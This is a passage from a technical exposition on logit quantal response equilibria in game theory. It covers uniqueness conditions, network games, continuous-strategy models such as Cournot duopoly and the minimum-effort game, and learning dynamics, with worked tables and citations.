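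Ma uses these unique equilibria to compute approximate Nash equilibria, a problem that is intractable for multiplayer games in general. A logit player maximizes expected payoff plus μ times entropy. Since the entropy of n probabilities lies between 0 and log n, the player loses at most μ log n compared with a best response. For games with several stages, Ma's algorithm gradually moves all players towards the logit equilibrium of each stage. In tests with three players and five stages, smaller noise brought the result closer to a Nash equilibrium but took longer, with 200,000 iterations at a noise of 0.1 and 20 million at 0.001.

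### Self-defeating gains

The proof also works if the right side is negative. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call a game stable if the right side is never positive. They study large populations, where p(a) is the share of people choosing action a. In a stable game, when a small group changes action, the payoff of the action it leaves improves at least as much as the payoff of the action it joins. Road traffic is the standard example, because drivers who move to a faster road slow it down and speed up the road they left.

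*Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) proves that a stable game has exactly one equilibrium at every noise level. The theorem also covers probit and any other rule that comes from smoothly distributed payoff shocks, because every such rule maximises expected payoff minus some convex cost of concentrating the probabilities. That cost replaces entropy in the proof. The paper also proves that a population whose members revise their choices one by one, with shocks, moves towards this equilibrium from any starting point.

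In Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose members of one population meet at random and get payoffs of w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a draw. The right side is then −(w − l)/2 times the sum of the squared differences between p and q, so the game is stable exactly when w ≥ l.

If a loss subtracts more than a win adds (l > w), the proof fails, but equal shares are still the only equilibrium. Logit players choose actions with higher payoffs more often, so the most common action, say Rock, also has the highest payoff. Rock's payoff is w × [Scissors' share] − l × [Paper's share], and Paper's is w × [Rock's share] − l × [Scissors' share]. Rock's payoff can be at least as high as Paper's only if Scissors is at least as common as Paper. Scissors' payoff must then also be at least as high as Paper's, which is possible only if Paper is as common as Rock, so all three shares are equal. However, once λ exceeds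 6/(l − w), small departures from equal shares grow and the population cycles.

Stability adds less for ordinary games between separate players, where a player's payoffs do not depend on that player's own probabilities. In a two-player game, reversing the sign of one player's change reverses the sign of the right side, so if the right side is never positive, it must always be zero. The 2009 paper proves the same for any number of players. The only stable two-player games are those equivalent to zero-sum games. The extension matters when people interact with others in their own population.

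In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) apply a similar condition to policy design. They look for tolls and subsidies that produce the behaviour a planner wants, such as drivers avoiding a collision. These are of little use if they also allow a second, worse equilibrium. To rule that out, they collect all the players' costs in one matrix C and require C plus its transpose to be positive semidefinite, which makes the right side of the identity zero or negative. They then use a 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen to prove that there is exactly one logit equilibrium at every positive noise level.

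The matrix may include penalties that depend on a player's own probabilities, and these can make a game stable when it otherwise would not be. In the effort game, suppose each action's payoff is reduced by k times the player's own probability of choosing it. This subtracts 2k(δ₁² + δ₂²) from the right side. If k is at least 0.5, the right side is never positive, so the game has one equilibrium however precise the players are.

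Congestion can guarantee a unique equilibrium even when people contribute to it unequally. Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, study cases such as electric-car charging, where drivers with different energy needs choose between stations. They prove that there is one logit equilibrium at every noise level if a station's congestion cost depends only on its own users and never falls as more people of any type use it. If there were two equilibria, every type of driver would find the station whose cost rose most from the first to the second relatively less attractive. They would use it no more than before, so its cost could not have risen. No station's cost could therefore have risen, and the same argument in reverse shows that none could have fallen, so the two equilibria must be the same.

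Their counterexample has two options, with people spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A person's payoff is the share of people who choose the same option, minus a penalty that depends on the person's position x, which is x for the first option and 1 − x for the second. Any point on the line can be the boundary between the two groups in a Nash equilibrium. With any logit noise, the even split is the only equilibrium. If a share A chooses the first option, its advantage over the second for a person at x is 2(A − x). The share of noisy players who choose the first option rises with A, but always by less than A does, so the two shares can be equal at only one value of A.

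### Melo's condition

Many games have a right side that is sometimes positive, but small compared with the noise. Melo (2022), in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria*, treats logit together with related rules such as nested logit, and uses variational inequalities, a general way to write equilibrium conditions. In this form, p is an equilibrium if no move from p towards other probabilities raises the players' payoffs at the margin, where payoffs include the entropy term. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) and *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) restate Melo's results for network games. The equilibrium is unique if the game with entropy included is strictly monotone. For logit, this means that for any two different sets of positive probabilities p and q,

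[sum of (p(a) − q(a)) × (π(a; p) − π(a; q))] < μ × [sum of D(p, q) + D(q, p)].

Two different equilibria would make the two sides equal, so a game that meets the condition cannot have both. Zero-sum and stable games meet it at every noise level. Any other finite game meets it if μ is large enough, because D(p, q) + D(q, p) is at least 4δ² by Pinsker's inequality, where δ is the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q. In the effort game the left side is 2δ₁δ₂, which is at most δ₁² + δ₂², so μ > 1/4 is enough. This matches the contraction bound of λ = 4, and both results depend on P(1 − P) being at most 1/4.

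The condition is more useful in networks, where it depends on who is linked to whom. Suppose each player plays the effort game with every neighbour and chooses one effort level for all of them. The left side is then the sum of 2δᵢδⱼ over all linked pairs, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix times the sum of the squared δs. This eigenvalue lies between the average and the highest number of links per player. The game has only one equilibrium if λ is below 4 divided by this eigenvalue.

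If a neighbour's high effort instead makes high effort less attractive, the sign reverses and the lowest eigenvalue, which is negative, determines the limit. The table gives the guarantees for 17 players.

| Network | Most links of any player | Largest eigenvalue | Lowest eigenvalue | Unique below, if neighbours encourage | Unique below, if neighbours discourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | −1.97 | λ = 2 | λ = 2.03 |
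| Star (one hub) | 16 | 4 | −4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1 |
| Everyone linked | 16 | 16 | −1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 4 |

Simply summing the slopes over neighbours would guarantee uniqueness in the star only when λ is below 0.25. Adding players to a ring does not weaken the guarantee, because each player still has two neighbours. When everyone is linked, the guarantee depends strongly on whether neighbours encourage or discourage each other. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) had already found that whether a Nash equilibrium is unique depends on the lowest eigenvalue, the curvature of payoffs and the strength of the interaction.

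Both network papers use uniqueness to study Q-learning, in which players estimate the value of each action from experience and favour the actions that look better. The rest points of the usual smooth form of Q-learning are exactly the logit equilibria. Both papers prove that, when the condition holds, learning converges to the only logit equilibrium. Unlike Ma's proof, theirs do not require payoffs to sum to zero.

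### The exact threshold

These tests are sufficient conditions, so a game that fails them may still have a single equilibrium. None of them gives the exact noise level at which an arbitrary game goes from several equilibria to one. Harris, McCallum and Harre prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that, in games with two players and two actions each, the number of logit equilibria can change only at folds and at cusps, where two folds meet. The pitchfork in the effort game at c = 0.5 and λ = 4 is a cusp. The fold equations for these small games can be solved numerically. With more players or actions, an analyst can prove uniqueness above some noise level and trace known branches below it, but may still miss unknown branches there.

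A game with only one logit equilibrium at one noise level can have several at a higher one. Suppose that in a large population high effort always has a lower payoff than low effort. The difference is 0.1 when at least 30 per cent of people choose high effort and 1 when fewer than 20 per cent do, with a steady change in between. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose low effort. At λ = 20 there is one logit equilibrium, with almost no high effort. With more noise, at λ = 5, there are three. In one, 38 per cent of people choose high effort because it lowers their payoff by only 0.1. In another, 0.7 per cent choose it because it lowers their payoff by 1. The third lies between 20 and 30 per cent. At λ = 1 there is again only one, at 47.5 per cent.

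## Setting up the logit model with continuous strategies

A price, a quantity or a level of effort can usually take any value in a range, so a player has infinitely many actions. No single action can then have a positive probability of its own, except by special arrangement. The model instead describes a player's choice by a density f(x), a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of choosing an action in that interval. The logit rule becomes

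f(x) = exp(λπ(x)) / [integral of exp(λπ(s)) over all available actions s],

where π(x) is the expected payoff of action x against the other players' densities. A logit equilibrium is a density for each player such that every density is the logit response to the others. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2000) credits this extension to a 1995 thesis by G. Lopez.

The formula differs from the finite one only in having an integral where the sum was. The relative density of two actions still depends only on the difference in their payoffs. Differentiating the formula gives

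f′(x) = λπ′(x)f(x),

so the density rises where the expected payoff rises and peaks where it peaks.

### Cournot duopoly

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose quantities simultaneously, and the total determines the price. Let the quantities be x and y, each between 0 and 1, and let the price exceed the production cost by 1 − x − y per unit. The first firm's payoff is x(1 − x − y), which is negative if the firms together produce more than 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3.

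The rival's density affects a firm's expected payoff only through its mean, m:

x(1 − x − m) = [(1 − m)/2]² − [x − (1 − m)/2]².

The first term on the right does not depend on x, so it cancels from the logit formula. The second makes f(x) proportional to exp(−λ(x − (1 − m)/2)²), a normal curve with its peak at (1 − m)/2 and a variance of 1/(2λ), cut off at 0 and 1. Perkins and Leslie (2014) point out in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* that any payoff quadratic in the player's own action also leads to a truncated normal.

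In equilibrium, the curve that peaks at (1 − m)/2 has a mean of m.

| Precision λ | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.355 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.071 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.333 | 0 |

At λ = 10, mean output is above the Nash quantity, but the most likely output, 0.322, is below it. Cutting off the normal curve at 0 and 1 raises the mean, because it removes about 7 per cent of the curve at the lower end and almost nothing at the upper end. Each firm responds to its rival's higher mean output by slightly lowering its own most likely output. Average profit is 0.066, compared with 0.111 in the Nash equilibrium, mostly because a firm's own output varies so much.

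This game has only one logit equilibrium at each noise level. If the rival's mean rises by a small amount, the peak of the firm's density curve falls by half that amount, and the mean of a truncated normal moves by less than its peak does. The firm's mean therefore changes by at most half as much as the rival's. This makes the response of each firm's mean to its rival's a contraction, so only one pair of means can occur in equilibrium, and the means determine the densities.

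### Finer and finer grids

A continuous strategy is an idealisation, since prices come in cents and experimenters often let subjects choose only whole numbers. The finite and continuous models nearly agree when the available choices are closely spaced. If the available outputs are 0, h, 2h and so on up to 1, the logit probability of output x is exp(λπ(x)) divided by the sum of such terms over the grid. Multiplying that sum by h approximates the integral in the denominator of f, so the probability of each grid point is close to h × f(x). As the grid becomes finer, the probability of each point shrinks to zero and the probability of any interval approaches the area under f over that interval.

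| Available outputs | Mean output at λ = 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 (steps of 0.25) | 0.340 |
| 11 (steps of 0.1) | 0.348 |
| 101 (steps of 0.01) | 0.355 |
| Every number from 0 to 1 | 0.355 |

The coarse grids give a lower mean because they overweight an output of exactly 0. That grid point covers only half a step of the range but counts as much as any other.

The payoff-shock derivation is harder to extend to a continuum of actions. The largest of n independent Gumbel draws grows roughly like log n, so with infinitely many actions there is no largest payoff to choose. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* reports no known rigorous derivation of the continuous formula from mistakes in calculating payoffs, and questions whether the difficulty is only technical. The entropy derivation carries over with integrals in place of sums, so the entropy of a density f is minus the integral of f(x) log f(x). A logit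 player never puts positive probability on a single action, because that would make the entropy minus infinity.

### The base measure

An evenly spaced grid contains an assumption that is easy to overlook. If half the grid points lie between 1 and 2, a player with infinite noise chooses a number in that range half the time. The base measure is the distribution that such a player follows, and in the formula above it is uniform. For a base measure with density g(x), the general formula is

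f(x) proportional to g(x) × exp(λπ(x)).

Suppose two firms sell similar products at prices x and y between 1 and 4. The first sells 4 − x + y/2 units, the second sells 4 − y + x/2, and neither has any costs. The Nash price is 8/3, or about 2.67. One economist models each firm as choosing a price, with a uniform base measure over prices. Another models the same firms, with the same prices and profits, as choosing the logarithm of price, with a uniform base measure over logarithms, perhaps because sellers think in percentages. An interval of logarithms of a given length covers a wider range of prices when prices are high, so the second model's density over prices has an extra factor of 1/x.

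| Precision λ | Mean price, uniform over prices | Mean price, uniform over log prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.64 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 2.67 | 2.67 |

A base measure with density g has the same effect as adding μ log g(x) to the payoff of action x. The log-price model therefore behaves as if charging price x reduced a firm's payoff by μ log x. This reduction disappears as the noise goes to zero, but at moderate noise, fitting λ to observed prices will give different estimates in the two models.

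The definition of an action matters in the same way. In the effort game with c = 0.6 and λ = 4, players who choose between high and low effort choose high effort 13 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each player names a probability of high effort and a computer makes the draw. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) notes that some experimenters use this method. If the base measure is uniform over probabilities, the density is proportional to exp(λx(m − 0.6)), where x is the probability a player names and m is the average probability the partner names. In the only equilibrium, the average named probability is 45 per cent. The payoffs and λ are unchanged, but players now spread their choices over a range of probabilities instead of two actions.

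No theorem determines which base measure is right. *The Continuous Logit Dynamic and Price Dispersion* (Lahkar and Riedel, 2014) suggests interpreting it as the rate at which people who reconsider their choice think of each alternative. The paper sets this rate equal for all prices, but a seller who thinks mainly of round numbers or small percentage changes would have a different one.

### Why an equilibrium exists

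With finitely many actions, a player's choice is a finite list of probabilities, and Brouwer's theorem applies. With continuous strategies, the choice is a density, and the set of all densities is infinite-dimensional, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Schauder's theorem says that a continuous map from a compact convex set of functions into itself has a fixed point. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The set of all densities is not compact. For example, the densities 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1 all lie between 0 and 2, but they oscillate faster as n grows, and no subsequence converges to a limiting curve. To use Schauder's theorem, we therefore need a smaller set of densities that is compact and convex and that the logit response map sends into itself.

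Perkins and Leslie do this for any number of players whose payoffs are bounded and change at a limited rate as actions change. Suppose a player's actions form an interval of length L, the player's payoffs differ by at most R, and changing the player's own action changes the payoff by at most K per unit.

1. Whatever the others do, the player's expected payoffs also differ by at most R. The logit density therefore lies between exp(−λR)/L and exp(λR)/L.
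2. The slope of the density is λπ′(x)f(x), so its size is at most λK × exp(λR)/L.
3. Consider all densities that obey both limits. Averaging two of them gives another, so the set is convex. The limit on steepness rules out ever faster oscillation, and a theorem of Arzelà and Ascoli then makes the set compact.
4. A small change in the others' densities changes the player's expected payoff by a small amount at every action at once, so it changes the logit response only slightly. The response map is continuous.
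5. By steps 1 and 2, every logit response lies in the set. Doing the same for each player gives a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself, and Schauder's theorem provides a fixed point, which is a logit equilibrium.

The limits on the density from step 1 can be very loose. In the Cournot game, payoffs range from −1 to 0.25, so at λ = 10 step 1 only limits the density to between about 1/268,000 and 268,000, while the equilibrium density stays between 0.02 and 1.93. The proof needs only finite limits, so it doesn't help locate the equilibria or count them.

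Lahkar and Riedel also show that, if payoffs are continuous, any limit of logit equilibria as noise vanishes is a Nash equilibrium.

### Payoffs that jump

In many economic games, a player's payoff jumps when a bid or price changes slightly. A slightly higher bid wins the auction, and a slightly lower price wins the customer. The steps above don't cover these games directly, but noise in the players' choices removes most of the difficulty. In a first-price auction for a prize worth V, a bidder who bids x against one rival has an expected payoff of (V − x) × F(x), where F(x) is the probability that the rival bids less than x. If the rival's bids have a density, F is continuous, and so is the expected payoff. *The Logit Equilibrium* (2002) covers a class of games in which payoffs depend on rank.

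Lahkar and Riedel study a price game in which many sellers may charge the same price. In Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd's 1983 model, some customers see one seller's price, while others see two and buy at the lower one. Suppose half the customers are of each type, there are as many customers as sellers, and all of a seller's rivals charge 0.8. A price just below 0.8 attracts 1.5 customers on average and earns almost 1.2. A price just above 0.8 attracts 0.5 customers on average and earns about 0.4. The seller has no best response, because it can always earn more by moving from a price below 0.8 to one slightly closer to 0.8. The logit response is still well defined. At λ = 10, its density is nearly 3,000 times as high just below 0.8 as just above.

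Lahkar and Riedel prove that an equilibrium exists from the fact that a price distribution can put positive probability on at most countably many prices. Payoffs jump only at those prices, and countably many points do not affect an integral. The logit response therefore varies continuously with the distribution of prices even though payoffs do not.

*The Nash Demand Game Revisited* proves existence in a bargaining game where payoffs jump especially sharply. Two players each claim a share of a cake. They receive their claims if these add up to no more than the whole cake, and nothing otherwise. The proof uses cumulative distributions instead of densities. Because the density is bounded, the cumulative distribution can rise only at a bounded rate, so the possible distributions again form a compact set. The paper then computes the symmetric equilibrium for players who care only about their share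 of a cake of size 1.

| Noise μ | Average claim | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.170 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.316 |
| 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.436 |

A player who claims slightly too much loses everything, while one who claims slightly too little loses only the difference. Players at μ = 0.1 are precise enough to respond to this and claim well below half. At μ = 0.05, the opponent's claim is more predictable, so players need less caution. At μ = 1, the payoffs hardly influence the claims.

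### Strategies without an upper limit

If actions can be arbitrarily large, the integral in the logit formula may be infinite, and then there is no logit response. Suppose a Cournot firm can produce any amount at no cost and the price cannot fall below zero. Every output above some level earns zero profit, so exp(λπ(x)) equals 1 from there on and its integral is infinite. Setting a maximum output makes the integral finite, but the prediction then depends on the maximum. Against a rival who produces 1/3, a logit firm with λ = 10 chooses an output that drives the price to zero 18 per cent of the time if the maximum output is 1, and 86 per cent of the time if it is 10.

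With a positive production cost, large outputs lose money in proportion to their size, so exp(λπ(x)) shrinks fast enough for the area under it to be finite at every positive λ. Slower losses may not be enough. For example, if the payoff of a large action x falls only like −log x, then exp(λπ(x)) is proportional to x^(−λ) for large x, and the area is finite only when λ is above 1. The player then has a logit response only when the noise is low enough.

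Another solution is to use a base measure with finite total mass, such as one with density exp(−x). If payoffs are bounded above, every player then has a logit response at any noise level. But the modeller's choice of base measure determines how often players take very large actions that give the same payoff.

### Drifting towards higher payoffs

So far, players have chosen from the whole range at once. Anderson and colleagues derive the same density from players who make only small adjustments. Each player moves in the direction in which expected payoff rises, at a speed equal to its slope, and random shocks disturb the movement:

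change in x = π′(x) × [small time step] + σ × [random normal shock].

The shocks have mean zero and a variance equal to the time step, and σ sets their size. The players cannot leave the allowed range. To follow a player's distribution over time, let F(x, t) be the probability that the player's action at time t is at most x. Anderson and colleagues show that

[rate of change of F] = −π′(x)f(x) + μf′(x), where μ = σ²/2.

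This is the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that drift and diffuse. The first term is the drift. If payoffs rise with x, players move up past x, leaving fewer below it. The second term is the effect of the shocks, which on net move players from more crowded to less crowded places. If the density rises with x, more players are just above x than just below it, so more cross downward than upward.

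The distribution stops changing when the two terms cancel, that is, when μf′(x) = π′(x)f(x). This is the slope condition for the logit density with λ = 1/μ, so every steady state is a logit equilibrium. Normal shocks to adjustment therefore produce the logit formula without Gumbel shocks to payoffs. In the Cournot game, a precision of λ = 10 corresponds to σ = 0.45.

The derivation still depends on the choice of base measure. If sellers adjust the logarithm of their price in this way, with shocks of constant size in percentage terms, the same argument leads to the equilibrium that is uniform over log prices at infinite noise. Players also need a lot of information for the process to work. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* criticises an earlier version for assuming that players know the exact distribution of everyone else's choices, when they see only the choices that others happen to make.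 Anderson and colleagues defend the assumption for experiments with random matching, in which experienced subjects learn to respond to average behaviour rather than to their latest opponent.

### Potential plus entropy

A steady state is of little interest if play never reaches it. Anderson and colleagues prove that play does reach one in potential games, in which a single function V records every player's gain from changing their own action. For the Cournot game, the function is

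V = x + y − x² − y² − xy.

The potential function's slope in x is 1 − 2x − y, the same as the slope of the first firm's payoff in x. Its slope in y likewise equals the slope of the second firm's payoff in y. The minimum-effort game and the standard public goods game also have potential functions.

Without noise, each player's movement towards a higher payoff raises V. With noise, the quantity that rises is

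[expected value of V] + [sum over players of μ × entropy of the player's density].

Anderson and colleagues show that its rate of change is the sum over players of the integral of (rate of change of F)²/f. That rate can't be negative, and it is zero only when no player's distribution is changing. Since the quantity also has an upper limit, the distributions must approach the logit conditions. If a game has several logit equilibria, the starting distributions determine which one the players reach.

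The Cournot game at μ = 0.1 illustrates the trade-off between expected potential and entropy. If both firms choose uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected potential is 0.083 and the entropy is zero, so the total is 0.083. If both always produce the Nash quantity, the potential is at its maximum of 0.333, but the entropy is minus infinity. In the logit equilibrium, the expected potential is 0.257 and the entropy terms are −0.055, so the total is 0.202, the highest possible.

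### A population that revises its choices

Lahkar and Riedel's continuous logit dynamic has people reconsider from time to time and jump to a new action drawn from the logit density. If P(A) is the share of a large population whose actions lie in a set A, then

[rate of change of P(A)] = [logit probability of A, given current behaviour] − P(A).

If everyone starts at an output of 0.5, 37 per cent are still there after one unit of time, and the rest have spread over the whole range. Under the drift process, everyone would leave 0.5 at once but stay close to it at first. The two processes have the same resting points, the logit equilibria, but differ in how people get there.

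Lahkar and Riedel prove that the dynamic has exactly one path from every starting distribution if payoffs are bounded and respond smoothly enough to the population's behaviour. The published version, *The logit dynamic for games with continuous strategy sets*, proves that paths starting from a bounded density converge to logit equilibria in potential games, where potential plus entropy again rises along every path. It proves the same convergence for the continuous counterpart of stable games. Perkins and Leslie extend the convergence result to two-player zero-sum games. They also show that players in these games converge to a logit equilibrium when they respond by logit to the record of their opponent's past actions, so they need not know the opponent's distribution in advance.

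One of Perkins and Leslie's examples is a matching-pennies game in which players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The first player earns (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) and the second loses the same amount. Any two distributions with an average of 1/2 form a Nash equilibrium, but the only logit equilibrium has both players choosing uniformly. Every action earns the same when the opponent's average is 1/2, so each player's logit distribution equals the base measure, which is uniform here.

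Convergence can also fail. In the Burdett–Judd price game, a seller who changes price tends to make the same change more attractive to others, the opposite of what happens in a stable game. Simulations with finite price grids had shown prices cycling. Lahkar and Riedel prove that, over any fixed length of time, the path on a sufficiently fine grid stays as close as desired to the continuous path. This suggests that the continuous model cycles too, but they acknowledge that it does not prove it. The fixed length of time may be too short to reveal long-run behavior, and the cycles might shrink to nothing as the grid becomes finer.

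### Games that move between states

In traffic, each driver's steering and braking affect both the current risk and where every car will be a moment later. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) models this as a Markov game, in which the players' actions determine their immediate rewards and the probability of each possible next state. A strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. In a logit equilibrium, each player in each state chooses actions by the logit rule, based on long-run expected payoffs, with later payoffs discounted.

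Pham and colleagues assume that the state and action sets are compact, that rewards are bounded, and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with states and actions. They state that a logit equilibrium exists at every λ. Their proof has the same outline as the one for an interval. The set of strategies is compact, long-run payoffs vary continuously with strategies, and logit responses vary continuously with payoffs, so Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Schauder's, gives an equilibrium. They write the logit formula as a sum over actions, but continuous actions require an integral with a base measure.

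The argument works if there are finitely many states, but its first step fails with a continuum of states, which the traffic model needs. A sequence of strategies that switch between braking and accelerating ever more rapidly as a car's position changes has no limiting strategy, just as the oscillating densities had no limiting curve. The logit rule prevents a player's density from oscillating too fast across actions, but not across states. A driver's response in one state depends on what the other drivers do in that state, and their behaviour may change abruptly between nearby states.

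## One equilibrium or several when strategies are continuous

Schauder's theorem guarantees that a game with continuous strategies has at least one logit equilibrium, but there may be more. In finite games with little noise, every strict pure equilibrium has a logit equilibrium near it. This can fail completely when strategies are continuous. Some games with infinitely many pure Nash equilibria have a single logit equilibrium at every noise level, while others have several.

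### The minimum-effort game with any effort allowed

Suppose n players each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and each receives the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. If everyone chooses 0.7, a player who raises their effort gets a lower payoff because the minimum stays the same. A player who reduces their effort also gets a lower payoff, because the minimum falls by the full reduction and they save only c times that amount. Every common effort is a Nash equilibrium for the same reason. There are also infinitely many mixed equilibria in which players randomise between two efforts. Goeree and Holt note that a higher c makes the higher of the two efforts more likely in each of them.

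The two-action effort game from the earlier sections is the two-player version with efforts limited to 0 and 1, except for a constant added to all payoffs, which does not affect logit choice probabilities.

Let F(x) be the probability that a player chooses an effort of at most x. A little extra effort at x raises the minimum only if all the others choose more than x, which has probability (1 − F(x))^(n−1), and it always costs c. The slope of the expected payoff is the difference between the two, so the logit density satisfies

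μf′ = f × [(1 − F)^(n−1) − c].

Since f is the slope of F, both sides can be integrated from 0 to x. With two players the result is

μ[f(x) − f(0)] = (1 − c)F(x) − F(x)²/2.

The density at any effort therefore depends only on the probability F below that effort and on one unknown number, f(0). A small amount of probability dF covers an interval of efforts of length dF/f, and these lengths must add up to 1, the length of the whole range. A higher f(0) raises the density at every value of F, which reduces the total length. Only one f(0) makes the total equal to 1, so there is one symmetric equilibrium at every positive noise level.

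There are no asymmetric equilibria either. Suppose that, from some effort upwards, player 1 has more probability below x than player 2 has. Player 2 then faces an opponent who is more likely to choose a low effort, so extra effort is worth less to player 2 than to player 1, and the ratio f₁/f₂ rises. The gap between the players' cumulative probabilities therefore keeps widening, but it must be zero at the top of the range, where both equal 1. The players must therefore have the same density. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) proved this uniqueness result in *Minimum-effort coordination games* and showed that efforts fall when effort costs more or the group is larger.

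| Precision λ | Mean effort, two players, c = 0.6 | Mean effort, two players, c = 0.4 | Mean effort, three players, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (limit) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When c = 0.6 and λ = 10, the game with only two actions has three equilibria, in which players choose high effort 0.25%, 67% and 98% of the time. If players can also choose any effort in between, the game has only one equilibrium, with a mean effort of 0.34.

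To find the limit as noise vanishes, integrate the equation over the whole range of efforts:

μ[f(1) − f(0)] = 1/n − c.

The fraction 1/n is the probability that a given player has the lowest effort, which is when extra effort raises that player's payoff. If nc is below 1, the density at the highest effort exceeds the density at the lowest by an amount that grows without limit as μ shrinks, so choices concentrate at the highest effort. If nc is above 1, they concentrate at the lowest. If nc equals 1, the two densities are equal for every μ, and choices concentrate at an effort of 1/n as μ shrinks.

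With two players, the dividing line is c = 1/2, the same as for risk dominance. With three players it is c = 1/3, whereas the principal branch of the three-player game with two actions changes direction at c = 1/4. At c = 0.3, therefore, the principal branch leads to low effort if the three players have two actions, but if they can choose any effort in the range, the only equilibrium approaches the highest effort.

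When there is only one equilibrium, history also has no long-run effect. Goeree and Holt point out that players who gradually adjust their efforts towards higher payoffs, with random shocks, reach the logit equilibrium of this game from any starting point. If a group's effort collapsed when the noise rose, it would eventually recover if the noise fell again.

### Why the other common efforts disappear

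When c = 0.6, the smallest loss from a mistake at the high-effort equilibrium of the two-action game is 0.4. With continuous efforts, a player who falls short of the common effort by a distance d loses only 0.4d, which can be arbitrarily small, so players make small mistakes at any positive noise level. A player loses less by falling short of the common effort than by exceeding it by the same distance, so efforts below the common level are more frequent than efforts above it. The best response to a slightly lower minimum is a slightly lower effort, so players have no incentive to return to the original level.

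A grid of efforts with steps of size δ sets a minimum loss from a mistake. A player who drops one step below a common effort loses (1 − c)δ, and the probability of that mistake is roughly exp(−λ(1 − c)δ). The common effort can remain an equilibrium only if this probability is small, so λδ must exceed some number that depends on c. At c = 0.6, that number is about 7 for any common effort above the lowest. An effort of 0.7 then requires a λ of about 70 with steps of 0.1, and about 700 with steps of 0.01. On a continuous range, no finite λ is enough.

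The order of the limits therefore matters. If the grid is fixed and λ rises, every common effort eventually has a logit equilibrium near it, but only one equilibrium remains if λ is fixed and the grid becomes finer. The continuous model is a good approximation to a fine grid only while λ is well below 7/δ.

### Mistakes whose cost grows with the square of the distance

The limit also depends on how payoffs fall away from a common effort. Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, studies players who each receive

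a × [group's effort statistic] − b × [distance between that statistic and own effort]²,

where a and b are positive and the statistic may be the lowest effort, the median or another rank. Yi proves that, as noise vanishes, the logit equilibrium approaches the highest effort for any number of players and any such a and b.

The reason is easiest to see when two players choose between neighbouring efforts δ apart and the statistic is the lowest effort. A player who chooses the higher effort gains aδ if the partner does too, and loses bδ² otherwise. The higher effort is therefore better if the partner chooses it with a probability above bδ/(a + bδ), which goes to zero as δ shrinks. In the game with linear costs, this threshold is c, however small δ is.

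The result relies on players accounting for their own small influence on the statistic. If they ignore this influence, and payoffs depend on a rank below the median, the limit is the lowest effort instead. Yi shows that ordinary logit players in very large groups behave the same way if the number of players grows faster than roughly λ² as the noise vanishes.

Experiments suggest that the size of the steps between effort levels also affects how people play. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of nine play a median game with seven effort levels, and the groups stayed at the median of their first round, which fits the continuous prediction poorly. Yi calculates that raising effort by one level would have increased a player's payoff only if each of the other players did so with a probability above 0.39. With 101 levels, that threshold falls to 0.17. In a later experiment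 with 101 levels and groups of five or seven, 18 of 36 groups reached the highest effort and 16 remained close to where they started.

### A continuous game with three equilibria

Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, and both receive the product xy. Both-1, both-(−1) and both-0 are Nash equilibria. If the partner's choices have mean m, the expected payoff of x is mx, so the logit density is proportional to exp(λmx). Its mean is coth(λm) − 1/(λm), where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent and the expression equals 0 at m = 0. A higher mean for one player raises the other's, so both players must have the same mean in equilibrium, and

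m = coth(λm) − 1/(λm).

For small m, the right side is close to λm/3, and it flattens as m moves away from zero. So when λ is at most 3, the only solution is m = 0, where both players choose uniformly, and when λ is above 3, there are three solutions. At λ = 5, the means are 0 and about ±0.73, and the players earn 0.53 on average at the outer equilibria and 0 at the middle one.

If the only actions are −1 and 1, the equation becomes m = tanh(λm), and the threshold is λ = 1. In general, the slope of a player's mean response is λ times the variance of that player's choices. At the uniform equilibrium, that variance is 1 with two actions and 1/3 with a continuous range.

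| Evenly spaced actions from −1 to 1 | Several equilibria above |
|---|---|
| 2 | λ = 1 |
| 3 | λ = 1.5 |
| 11 | λ = 2.5 |
| 101 | λ = 2.94 |
| Every number in the range | λ = 3 |

In the product game, the threshold levels off as the grid becomes finer, while in the minimum-effort game it grows like 1/δ. Small mistakes lower a player's payoff only slightly in both games, but they affect best responses differently. If both players slip from 1 to 0.9 in the product game, the best response is still 1, whereas if everyone slips from 0.8 to 0.7 in the minimum-effort game, the best response is 0.7.

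The product xy is also a potential function for this game. Above λ = 3, the middle equilibrium is no longer even a local maximum of expected potential plus entropy. Players who adjust gradually will leave it after a small disturbance and end up at one of the outer equilibria.

### Games in which payoffs depend on rank

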